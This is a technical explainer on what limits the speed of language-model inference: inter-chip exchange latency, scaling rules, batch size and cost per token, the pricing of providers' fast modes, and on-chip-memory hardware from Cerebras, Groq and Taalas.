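A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token, but its chips still have to exchange results in every layer, and each exchange adds a fixed delay. Engineers usually place whole experts on different chips, send each token's list of numbers to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and collect the results. The amount of data sent depends on how many experts a token uses and hardly at all on the number of chips, so this method sends less data than splitting every expert across all the chips. By the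 cube-root rule, a model that reads a tenth of its weights is a little over twice as fast as one of the same shape that reads them all.

### The square-root rule

How much slower a bigger model is depends on how its developers divide the extra weights between depth and width. In a family of models that DeepMind trained in 2022, the number of layers grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights, so the minimum time per token would grow roughly with the square root of the number of weights. (The layers contribute a power of 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 and reading the weights contributes 1/3, for a total of 1/2.) A model with 100 times as many weights would take about ten times as long per token, if each model runs on the number of chips that makes it fastest.

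Erdil checked this against measurements by a Google team under Reiner Pope, who ran three PaLM models on Google's TPU v4 chips in 2022 and reported the shortest time per token for each:

| Model | Measured (ms per token) | Square-root rule, starting from the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4 | 4 |
| PaLM 62B | 13 | 11.1 |
| PaLM 540B | 32 | 32.9 |

Erdil calls the agreement almost exact. The largest model fits very well, but the middle one is 17 percent slower than the rule predicts. Commercial speeds from 2024 also give some support. The fastest provider on NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. Based on that speed, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight model and 56 for Llama 405B, both close to the speeds providers offered.

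The rule is approximate. The simple formula leaves out several effects that should make large models slower still, and Erdil suggests that these happen to cancel out. The rule also describes conventional models. A mixture-of-experts model can grow by adding experts, which increases neither its number of layers nor the weights it reads for each token, so its total size is a poor guide to its speed.

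### An estimate for ideal hardware

Davies and colleagues published a more optimistic analysis in July 2025. They call their method LIMINAL, and they wanted to know how fast models could run if software wasted no time at all. Their basic equation is

time per token = max(arithmetic time, reading time) + L × r × s,

where s is the time for one complete exchange. In Erdil's formula the exchange time grows with the size of the group. Here it has two fixed values, 0.2 microseconds for groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds for larger ones. The researchers took these values from other kinds of very fast connections between chips, not from measurements on GPUs. They assume three exchanges per layer and allow at most 128 chips to share a layer, because beyond that the exchanges would take too long.

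Their basic chip has HBM3 memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. With 8-bit weights, one user and a context of about 4,000 tokens, they calculated these speeds in tokens per second:

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

At a context of 128,000 tokens, the two Llama models lose between 4 and 22 percent of their speed, and the 70-billion-weight model on eight chips loses the most. DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache, loses less than 1 percent.

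The DeepSeek figures are too low because they include time spent reading inactive weights. One of the researchers, Sankaralingam, has since corrected them in *Serving Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides that lists the active weights separately. The corrected speeds for DeepSeek-V3 are 522 tokens per second on eight chips and 2,400 on 128. The results for Llama 405B hardly change. For Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights, the slides give 2,600 tokens per second on 128 chips.

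With 128 chips, most of the benefit of faster memory is gone. Llama 405B has 126 layers, so three exchanges of 1.5 microseconds per layer add 567 microseconds per token. Even if the chips could read the weights instantly, the model could not exceed about 1,760 tokens per second. The limit would be 13,200 at 0.2 microseconds per exchange and 265 at 10 microseconds. Kimi K3, with 93 layers, could reach at most 2,390 tokens per second with exchanges of 1.5 microseconds, however few weights it used per token.

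Davies and colleagues varied the exchange time for 128 chips from 0.2 to 10 microseconds and compared the results with a group of eight chips whose exchanges always took 0.2 microseconds. With HBM3 memory, Llama 405B ran faster on the 128 chips even when their exchanges took 10 microseconds, because eight chips take so long to read the weights. But with faster memory that let each chip read 30 terabytes per second, the equation gives about 560 tokens per second for eight chips and 260 for 128 chips with 10-microsecond exchanges. The larger group would be faster only if its exchanges took less than about 4 microseconds. The researchers conclude that exchanges have to take around 1 microsecond, or much of the extra bandwidth is wasted.

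*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) criticises the study for underestimating current chips. The study assumes a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, but a B200 has 8. The correction matters most for small groups of chips. For Llama 405B, it almost doubles the speed on eight chips, from 86 tokens per second to about 170, but raises the speed on 128 chips by less than 40 percent, to about 1,080. The 128-chip result still contradicts the study's finding that no hardware with HBM3 memory could reach 1,000 tokens per second on such a model.

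According to the same critique, the researchers tested their method on much smaller systems than the ones it makes predictions for, and the exchange times may be too optimistic. In one test, the equation predicted 146 microseconds for a single large multiplication from Llama 405B on an H100, but the chip took 736. Davies and colleagues attribute the difference to kernel launches and to software that fetches weights too late. They also compared their method with a detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip. For the three models in the table, the simulated speeds were 44 to 64 percent of those LIMINAL predicts.

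### Standard software and the speeds of 2026

The two analyses differ by far more than their memory assumptions can explain. Erdil's detailed model puts the maximum for Llama 405B with 8-bit weights at 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s, compared with 776 in LIMINAL. Erdil's figure already includes a rough doubling of speed from using a small model to draft tokens in advance.

Most of the gap comes from the time per exchange. Erdil took the delays for the detailed model from the source code of NCCL. An all-reduce there takes

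6.8 + 1.2 × (c − 1) + 10 × log₂(v) microseconds,

where v is the number of servers that take part and c the number of chips in each. The first 6.8 microseconds are a base latency that applies to every exchange, however few chips are involved. Launching the kernel for each multiplication adds another 4. If 48 H100s in six servers share Llama 405B as a grid, one exchange takes about 22 microseconds, and more than half of that is due to the slower links between servers. With the kernel launch it comes to 26. Four of these in each of 126 layers take 13 milliseconds per forward pass, compared with 0.57 milliseconds in LIMINAL. Reading the weights takes only about 3.4 milliseconds, so this system spends most of its time on exchanges and kernel launches.

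Even with no delay from distance, the base latency and the kernel launches would take 10.8 microseconds per exchange, or 3.5 milliseconds for the 320 exchanges of Llama 3 70B. That limits the model to about 290 forward passes per second on any number of chips. The limit comes from software as much as from hardware, and engineers have been lowering it. *Beyond NCCL* describes an all-reduce for links between servers in which the GPUs start the exchange themselves, without waiting for the main processor. It is modestly faster than NVIDIA's library for messages between 256 kilobytes and 2 megabytes. But a single user of Llama 3 70B needs exchanges of only 16 kilobytes, so those sizes correspond to batches of 16 requests or more.

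A more radical approach is to replace the separate kernels with one. The program TileRT runs the whole forward pass as a single kernel that stays active on the GPU, so memory reads, arithmetic and exchanges can overlap. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that TileRT reached up to 500 tokens per second for one user on a single B200 server running GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion 8-bit weights. NVIDIA reports more than 1,000 tokens per second per user for Meta's 400-billion-weight Llama 4 Maverick on eight Blackwell chips, as measured by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In that record too, a small model drafted tokens in advance, so there were fewer forward passes per second than tokens.

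These speeds are well above the limit in Erdil's detailed model for H100s with standard software, which is 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3, a model close to GLM-5 in size. By the cube-root rule, the B200's higher bandwidth would raise that limit to about 290, so the rest of the improvement must come mainly from shorter delays or more tokens per pass. The structure of Erdil's formula still holds, but its base latency was specific to one software library, and good engineering can remove much of that latency.

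LIMINAL's estimates for a single server are closer to the measured speeds, but still too high. Its corrected figures for eight chips are 522 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 and 1,300 for Llama 4 Maverick. With the B200's actual bandwidth, both figures would nearly double, so the measured speeds are about half the theoretical limit or less. LIMINAL reports a similar gap in its own simulation.

The predictions of 2,000 tokens per second and more for the largest models have much less support. They depend on 128 chips completing each exchange in 1.5 microseconds, less than a quarter of the base latency in NCCL. Both of these records come from eight chips in one server, where the links are short and fast. SemiAnalysis notes that GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, while memory latency (the delay before the first requested byte arrives) has not improved. As chips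 read faster, such fixed delays take up a growing share of the time per token.

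## Serving many users at once, and the price of speed

Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so eight cost about $16 an hour. If they generate 200 tokens per second for one user, they produce 720,000 tokens in an hour, at a cost of $22 per million. In 2024, however, the fastest provider on NVIDIA chips sold Llama 3 70B for 90 cents per million tokens at 150 tokens per second. It could charge less because its chips processed many users' requests at once. The number of users sharing the chips affects both the cost of each token and how fast it arrives.

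### Sharing each read of the weights

A server that handles 100 requests at once takes the newest token of each, stacks the 100 lists of numbers into one table and multiplies that table by the weights, so each weight it loads serves all 100. Chips cost the same per second however many requests they serve, so the cost of a token depends on its share of chip time, which is the time of a forward pass divided by the batch size b. For one chip and a conventional model with short contexts, this is

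chip time per token = max( p × N / (B × b) , 2 × N / C ),

where p is again the bytes per weight, N the number of weights, B the memory bandwidth and C the arithmetic speed. A larger batch makes only the reading cheaper. The arithmetic takes the same time for every request and sets a floor on the cost. The two terms are equal at the critical batch size

b* = p × C / (2 × B).

For 16-bit weights, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when the batch size equals the number of FLOP a chip can do per byte it reads, which is 296 on the H100 and 281 on the B200. At a batch size of 296 on the H100, a 70-billion-weight model takes 0.14 milliseconds of chip time per token, compared with 42 for a single request, and the cost per million tokens falls from $23 to 8 cents. In this simple calculation, users lose no speed because the reading and the arithmetic overlap. Beyond 296 requests,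 each pass takes longer and tokens get no cheaper, so Erdil recommends running a second copy of the model instead.

The number of weights cancels out of the formula, so the critical batch size is the same for small and large conventional models. With 8-bit weights it stays at 296 on the H100, because that chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If a program stores weights in 4 bits but calculates in 16 bits, the critical batch size is only 74 requests.

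A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch than a dense model. A large batch uses nearly every expert, so the chips must read all the weights, but each request needs arithmetic only for its active weights. The critical batch size is therefore multiplied by the ratio of total to active weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, so the ratio is 18 and the critical batch size is about 5,400. For Kimi K3 it is about 8,000.

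*Reiner Pope* (2026) is a blackboard lecture recorded by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Pope, an engineer, led Google's measurements of the PaLM models and now runs the chip start-up MatX, in which Patel has invested. He derives the same rule but gets only 2,000 to 3,000 for DeepSeek, because he assumes that the model uses 32 of its 256 experts per token, a larger share than 37 billion active weights would allow. He says providers use two or three times the calculated size, since real chips fall short of their peak speeds.

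A server can process thousands of requests in a batch without making users wait long. Pope compares it to a railway where a train leaves every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. A request that just misses one train takes the next and gets its token within 40 milliseconds. With 2,000 requests per batch and 64 passes per second, such a system generates 128,000 tokens per second. Pope recalls that Google reported about a thousand times as much traffic for its Gemini models. A large provider can therefore fill its batches easily, but one with few customers has to charge more or accept a loss.

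The 20 milliseconds are roughly the time a chip takes to read its whole memory once. A provider fills the memory with weights and KV caches, and a slower pass would only give the chip time to read the same data twice. Pope calculates about 15 milliseconds for Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell. Davies and colleagues got a similar result when they enlarged the batch until it filled the memory of their hypothetical HBM3 chips. In most of their setups, each user then received about 42 tokens per second, or one token per 24-millisecond pass.

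### What users cannot share

A larger batch does not reduce the amount of KV cache the chips must read for each user. Davies and colleagues calculated the highest total throughput of 128 chips running Llama 3 70B. With contexts of about 4,000 tokens, it is 822,000 tokens per second, enough for nearly 20,000 users at 42 tokens per second each. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, 32 times as long, it is 26,000 tokens per second, enough for about 620 users at the same speed, or one thirty-second as many.

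Because of these caches, a conventional model may never reach its critical batch size. Each additional user of Llama 3 70B with a 4,000-token context adds about 150 billion FLOP and 1.3 gigabytes of memory reads, or roughly 110 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs 296 FLOP per byte before arithmetic becomes the limit, so no batch is large enough to reach that point. With a 16-bit cache, this model has a critical batch size only at contexts shorter than about 1,500 tokens. Compressing the cache or using sparse attention, in which the model uses only some of the earlier tokens, raises that length. Pope told Patel that in a system balanced for contexts of 100,000 tokens, doubling the context would halve the share of the arithmetic units in use.

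Traffic between chips also grows with the batch, because each request adds its own list of partial sums. Erdil estimates that with 100 requests per chip and lists of 10,000 numbers, transmitting the data adds about 16 microseconds to every all-reduce on a server with eight H100s. That is more than twice the 6.8-microsecond base latency of NVIDIA's standard library.

A Blackwell rack connects 72 GPUs through fast switches, but the links that leave a rack are typically about eight times slower, according to Pope. If a provider spreads a model's experts over two racks, half of the traffic between experts must use the slower links. NVIDIA is building larger racks, but Pope told Patel that weight, power, cooling and cable space are already close to their physical limits.

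### Why 100 times the money does not buy 100 times the speed

Patel asked Pope whether a customer who paid 100 times as much could get much faster output. A smaller batch shortens each forward pass because the chips read fewer caches and exchange less data. But the chips still have to read the weights even for a single user, which sets a maximum speed for any given hardware.

Eight H100s running Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights can serve as an example. Reading the weights takes 2.6 milliseconds, and the fixed delays of 160 ring exchanges add 2.2. Each user with a 4,000-token context adds 0.049 milliseconds for reading the cache and 0.010 for transmitting results. In total,

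time per forward pass = 4.85 + 0.059 × b milliseconds.

At $2 per chip and hour, this gives:

| Users | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 204 | $21.80 |
| 4 | 197 | 786 | $5.70 |
| 16 | 173 | 2,760 | $1.60 |
| 64 | 116 | 7,420 | $0.60 |
| 256 | 50 | 12,800 | $0.35 |

Serving 64 users at once instead of 256 makes each stream 2.3 times as fast and each token 1.7 times as expensive. Going from 16 users to one makes the stream only 18 percent faster, but each token costs over 13 times as much.

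The formula for the forward pass can be rearranged to give the cost directly. If s is the speed each user gets, then

cost per token = c / (1 − s / s_max),

where s_max is the speed at which the chips would run with no caches to read (206 tokens per second here) and c is the cost with a very large batch (26 cents per million tokens). Half the maximum speed costs twice the minimum, and 90 percent costs ten times the minimum. The last few percent, up to the speed of a single user, raise the cost to 83 times the minimum. More money cannot make these eight chips any faster.

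The money could pay for more chips, however, and in Erdil's simple model this is surprisingly cheap. At the group size that makes a large model fastest, chips spend about a third of each forward pass reading weights and two thirds exchanging data. If one chip would need time M to read all the weights, the group uses about 3 × M of chip time per pass. Dividing this by the critical batch size gives 3 × M / b* per token, three times the lowest possible cost. Llama 3 70B could then run at 234 tokens per second, ten times the speed of one chip, at three times the cost per token.

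Erdil calls this result unrealistic, because the simple model assumes that an exchange takes as long for one request as for 296. When a large group splits Llama 3 70B into a grid, it has to add up about 9 megabytes of partial results per request on each forward pass, or 2.6 gigabytes for 296 requests. By Erdil's formula, transmitting them takes nearly 5 milliseconds on 24 H100s in three servers, while the entire pass takes only 4.3 milliseconds in the simple model. A provider that wants high speed therefore has to keep the batch below the critical size, so fewer users share each read.

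### How steep the trade-off is

Erdil's full model includes this traffic, and compares the fastest set-up for each model with an "efficient" one. The efficient set-up suits a customer for whom the value of a token grows with a power of its speed. Erdil found that a power of about 3 fits the prices and speeds of 2024, although the caption of the results gives it as 4. All set-ups use H100s at $2 an hour, with a small model drafting tokens in advance. The fastest ones serve a single user, and their costs here follow from the rent and the speed:

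| Model | Fastest: tokens per second | Chips | Cost per million tokens | Efficient: tokens per second | Chips | Batch size | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (16-bit) | 199 | 125 | $349 | 128 | 23 | 197 | $0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 | 24 | $71 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 405B (8-bit) | 122 | 48 | $219 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit, leaked design) | 106 | 460 | $2,411 | 61 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |
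| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 | 14 | $36 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |

The fastest set-ups are at most twice as fast as the efficient ones but cost between 33 and about 650 times as much per token. DeepSeek-V3 has the smallest difference in cost. It is also the only model whose efficient set-up needs more chips than its fastest, probably because a large batch uses nearly all of its experts.

A provider would rarely choose a batch of one, because the first few extra users slow a system down so little. In an extreme example, Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips running Llama 3 70B with a short context produce 2,059 tokens per second for a single user, and 1,913 for each user in a larger batch. Each user loses 7 percent of the speed (rounded to 10 in the paper), but the system produces nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt, a gain that a batch of 32 would account for.

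The calculated loss of speed is small partly because the researchers assume that each exchange lasts 1.5 microseconds, regardless of how much data it carries. Exchanges take up about three quarters of the time per token in their calculation. With 32 users, an exchange has to carry half a megabyte, which takes more than a microsecond to send even once over the H100's links, so the real loss would be greater than 7 percent.

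The same study finds that a mixture-of-experts model slows only slightly as users join. This is doubtful because the study assumes that every expert is read from memory even for a single user, so it leaves out the extra reading that each new user causes.

New hardware improves the trade-off slowly. Erdil compares the V100, A100 and H100 and estimates that the speed available at a fixed cost per token rose by around 25 percent with each generation. The number of chips needed at that cost fell by half.

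### What providers charge for speed

Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude in February 2026. Patel says it offered 2.5 times the speed for 6 times the price. The speed-up is still "up to" 2.5 times, but fast mode now costs twice the standard price for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Output in fast mode costs $40 per million tokens for Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2.

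According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, customers get the same model in a "faster inference configuration" that generates text faster but does not shorten the wait for the first token. Pope thinks such speed-ups come mainly from smaller batches and partly from drafting several tokens in advance. Fast mode has its own usage limits and does not share stored conversations with standard mode, which suggests that Anthropic runs it on separate groups of chips. Anthropic says that a customer who turns it on in the middle of a conversation pays the full price for the entire context again.

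Smaller batches alone could explain a doubling of the price. In the example with eight H100s, going from 50 to 125 tokens per second raises the cost per token by a factor of 1.9. The close match with Anthropic's current premium is partly luck, since its models are different and it does not publish their batch sizes. Its original premium, a factor of 6, was far above the extra cost in this example.

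OpenAI sells a larger speed-up. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 50 tokens per second in standard mode and up to 300, six times as many, in Ultrafast mode, which runs on Blackwell GPUs. Dion Harris's post on NVIDIA's blog, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026), puts the speed-up at up to eight times. Standard mode costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a fast mode costs twice as much, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast at $60 and $300, six times the standard price.

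Serving fewer users could not make the eight H100s in the example six times as fast, because even a single user would get only four times the speed. If Astra's standard mode runs at a similar point on its own curve, OpenAI must also have shortened the forward pass or produced several tokens per pass. Harris reports that OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on NVIDIA's chips. For speed, OpenAI also serves GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, which keep the weights in on-chip memory.

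Advertised speeds are maximums, and providers guarantee much less. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed but guarantees enterprise customers only 80 tokens per second, and 50 for GPT-5.5.

Providers also sell slower service at a discount. OpenAI charges half the standard price for requests that can wait. Pope argued that a slow mode would save little, because each user needs the same arithmetic and cache reads whatever the batch size. OpenAI's discount doesn't show that a larger batch halves the cost, because delayed requests can run when the chips would otherwise be idle.

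These prices don't directly measure cost. Anthropic's premium fell by two thirds while the advertised speed-up stayed the same. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast until February 28, 2027, and six times from the next day, though the hardware is unlikely to change overnight. Competition may also affect prices, since the fast modes of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. Because the standard price also includes an unknown profit, generating a token faster could raise its cost by more or less than its price.

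Customers differ in how much they value speed. Anthropic recommends standard mode for long autonomous tasks and for work where cost matters more than speed. If the value of a token grew with the cube of its speed, as Erdil's fit to the 2024 market suggests, a token at 2.5 times the speed would be worth nearly 16 times as much, and everyone would buy fast mode even at six times the price.

### Many slow streams or a few fast ones

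If prices did follow costs, a fast stream would displace as many standard streams as it takes to bring in the same revenue. A GPT-6 Astra stream writing continuously at 50 tokens per second brings in $9 an hour from its output. At 300 tokens per second and the Ultrafast price, it brings in $324 an hour. The chips behind one Ultrafast stream could then run 36 standard streams, which together would write six times as many tokens. By the same calculation, one Claude stream in fast mode would displace five in standard mode.

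A company that runs its own models on a fixed stock of chips faces a similar choice. With 1,000 of the eight-chip servers in the example, it could run 256,000 streams of Llama 3 70B at 50 tokens per second each, 64,000 at 116, or 16,000 at 173. At the servers' maximum speed of 204 tokens per second per stream, it could run only 1,000 streams.

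## Keeping the whole model in on-chip memory

A B200 reads its HBM at 8 terabytes per second. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) gives a figure of 21,000 terabytes per second for the WSE-3, a dinner-plate-sized chip made by the Californian company Cerebras. The WSE-3 has no HBM and keeps weights and KV caches in SRAM, fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic circuits. Systems of this kind reached the highest serial speeds of 2026, but each chip holds so little that a large model needs dozens of them.

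### Why SRAM is fast and scarce

DRAM, the memory in HBM stacks, stores each bit as a small electric charge accessed through one transistor. SRAM usually needs six transistors per bit and therefore far more silicon. But manufacturers can build SRAM right next to the arithmetic circuits, in many small blocks that all deliver data at once. The chip designer Bajic points out in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that they can't do this with DRAM, because processors need a different manufacturing process. DRAM therefore sits on separate chips, which limits its bandwidth and uses more energy. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit access to off-chip DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

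The WSE-3 measures 21.5 centimetres on each side and half of its area is SRAM, yet it holds only 44 gigabytes. A Blackwell Ultra GPU has eight stacks of HBM3E that hold 36 gigabytes each, for a total of 288 gigabytes.

Newer manufacturing processes no longer add much on-chip memory. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras's first wafer had 18 gigabytes, the second 40 and the third 44. From the second to the third, the number of logic transistors grew by about 50 percent, but memory grew by only 10 percent. Since then SRAM cells have practically stopped shrinking, so a designer who wants more memory on a wafer has to give up arithmetic circuits.

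### One token's path through the wafers

Chip factories print many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and then cut them apart. Cerebras leaves 84 identical sections in one piece and wires them together. The resulting chip has about 900,000 working cores, each with about 49 kilobytes of its own SRAM. The operator loads the model's weights into this memory once, and they stay there.

Cerebras spreads Llama 3 70B over four wafers. If each holds 20 of the 80 layers, a token enters the first wafer as a list of 8,192 numbers, which spreads to the cores that hold the weights of layer 1. Each core multiplies its part of the list by its own weights, and the partial sums travel from core to core until they add up to the layer's result. That result goes to the cores of layer 2. After layer 20, the list leaves the wafer through a module that converts it to Ethernet, and the second wafer continues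 with layer 21. The fourth wafer computes the probabilities for the next token, and the chosen token goes back to the first wafer. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's model, with fixed weights and layers that follow one another across wafers.

This is pipeline parallelism, which does not speed up a single stream. Cerebras can accept that because each wafer is so fast by itself, and it has few alternatives. A wafer can exchange only 150 gigabytes per second with the outside, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU can send to its neighbours. The bandwidth is low because all 84 sections of the wafer must be printed identically for the wiring between them to line up. Circuits for external links would therefore have to appear in every section, including those in the middle, where no cable can reach them. Splitting each layer across wafers would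 need an exchange in every layer, which Xie and colleagues rule out at this bandwidth. A pipeline sends only one short list of numbers from each wafer to the next. For Llama 3 70B that list is 16 kilobytes, which takes 0.1 microseconds to send, plus a fixed network delay of about 5 microseconds.

In April 2025, Cerebras reported 2,500 tokens per second for Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size, or 400 microseconds per token. If all the cores of a wafer could work on each layer, reading the 16-bit weights would take 7 microseconds in total and the arithmetic 9. If each layer can use only a twentieth of a wafer's bandwidth and computing power, the arithmetic takes about 180 microseconds. Four trips between wafers add 20 microseconds. Even under the second assumption, half of the 400 microseconds is unaccounted for. It presumably goes into moving numbers between cores and waiting for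 sums to finish.

Results from two larger models also suggest that reading weights no longer limits speed. Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit weights at 969 tokens per second in 2024. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports 981 tokens per second for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, about 32 billion of them active. Cerebras stores each Kimi weight in 4 bits, so the Llama model uses about 50 times as many bytes of weights per token, at almost the same speed. Skipping inactive experts may save less time on a wafer than on a GPU, because each core reads only its own memory and the cores that hold those experts sit idle.

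### How many wafers a trillion weights need

At 8 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so the model needs at least 23 wafers. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 500 gigabytes and needs at least 12.

These minimums leave hardly any room for KV caches (12 gigabytes at 8 bits and 28 at 4 bits), and they assume that the weights can be split anywhere. In practice, each layer should stay whole on one wafer. If the model has 61 equal layers, as many as DeepSeek-V3 has, each layer takes 16.4 gigabytes at 8 bits, so only two fit on a wafer and the model needs 31 wafers. At 4 bits, five layers fit on a wafer and the model needs 13 wafers.

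In *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, Chieng (2026) works through such a calculation for Kimi K3, with 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and an average request of 256,000 tokens. The 2.8 trillion weights alone would fill 32 wafers. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries of Chieng's post, gives the total as 59 wafers. If that is right, nearly half of the SRAM is free for caches and other data. Kimi K3 needs comparatively little cache memory because 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the text. The other 24 layers need an ordinary cache for every request.

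Cerebras's newest direct links have a delay of 2 microseconds, so crossing 59 wafers takes 118 microseconds. Chieng gives speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for multi-trillion-weight models, or up to a millisecond per token. The crossings would take up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that time.

### Speeds reached on large and small models

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable model with a published speed on such hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 output tokens per second on Cerebras systems, up to 14 times the standard speed. The service began on August 13 as a preview for selected customers. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so we cannot use this figure to determine how speed depends on size. Among large models of known size, Kimi K2.6 is the best reference point, at 981 tokens per second.

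Five days later Cerebras (2026) presented the CS-4, a rack with three wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, explain that these are the same wafers as before, running at twice the clock speed. This doubles each wafer's bandwidth to 43,000 terabytes per second but leaves its memory at 44 gigabytes. The delay between wafers falls from 5 microseconds to 3 through switches, or 2 over direct links. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports more than 4,400 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, of which only about 5 billion are active.

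Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than GPUs. According to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, that ratio comes from GPT-OSS-120B alone, compared with unnamed GPU systems. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models and put its predecessor, the CS-3, at 2,000. The results for Sol and Kimi K2.6 are less than half that CS-3 figure. Doubling them would give 1,500 to 2,000 tokens per second, which is consistent with Chieng's range.

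Extrapolating from internal tests, the company also says that the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, 10 trillion weights need at least 114 wafers. Passing data between the wafers would take about 230 microseconds per token, which does not rule out 1,000 tokens per second, since that speed allows 1,000 microseconds per token. But the 38 racks holding the wafers would draw around 5 megawatts to run one copy of the model.

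NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX instead splits each layer across many small chips. NVIDIA licensed the technology from the start-up Groq in December 2025, and *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the LPX's launch in August. According to NVIDIA, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, and a rack holds 256 chips. Together they have 128 gigabytes of SRAM, about as much as three Cerebras wafers.

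Tensor parallelism over so many chips would normally be slow, because every exchange adds its fixed delay. The Groq design shortens that delay by planning all transfers in advance. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* explains that the chips have no caches that may or may not contain a needed number, so the compiler (the program that translates the model into instructions) can calculate exactly when each result will be ready. It assigns every transfer a link and a clock cycle before the model starts, so a chip can send data without first checking whether the receiver is ready or the link is free. According to NVIDIA, chips also send results in 320-byte pieces as soon as each piece is complete, while the rest of the multiplication continues.

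Artificial Analysis tested this system on Gemma 4 31B, a conventional Google model with 31 billion weights. The median speed was 3,382 tokens per second with a context of 10,000 tokens and 3,431 with 100,000, so the longer context did not slow the system down. NVIDIA's test on programming tasks gave a median of 4,767, and a fifth of the tasks ran at more than 5,500. A forward pass planned down to the clock cycle should take the same time for any text, so the differences in speed suggest that the system often produces several tokens per pass.

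### Weights built into the circuits

The start-up Taalas, which Bajic co-founded, goes further and makes the weights part of the chip's circuits. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B and needs no HBM, liquid cooling or fast links to other chips. Bajic gives its speed as 17,000 tokens per second per user, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on ordinary questions in the public demo. When asked for a 100-page book, the chip returned a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds.

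At 17,000 tokens per second, a token takes 59 microseconds, or less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. The B200's bandwidth would allow at most 2,000 tokens per second for a model of this size with 4-bit weights. The HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Bajic acknowledges that its answers are somewhat worse than the same model's on a GPU.

A finished HC1 can never run another model, though users can change the context length and add small sets of extra weights to adapt its behaviour. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the more than 100 layers of material in the chip differ from one model to the next, and that Taalas needs about two months to prepare a new design. Taalas's second-generation chip is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, whose chips it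 plans to combine with GPUs (AMD, 2026).

The only result for a large model is a simulated one. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, with its 671 billion weights spread over many chips. At that speed, each of the model's 61 layers would have to finish in 1.4 microseconds, including all transfers between chips.

The fastest results come from the models that do the least work per token:

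| Hardware | Model | Weights (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Tokens per second | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 8 | 17,000 | 0.06 |
| Cerebras CS-4 | GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 5 | 4,400 | 0.23 |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 31 | 3,431 | 0.29 |
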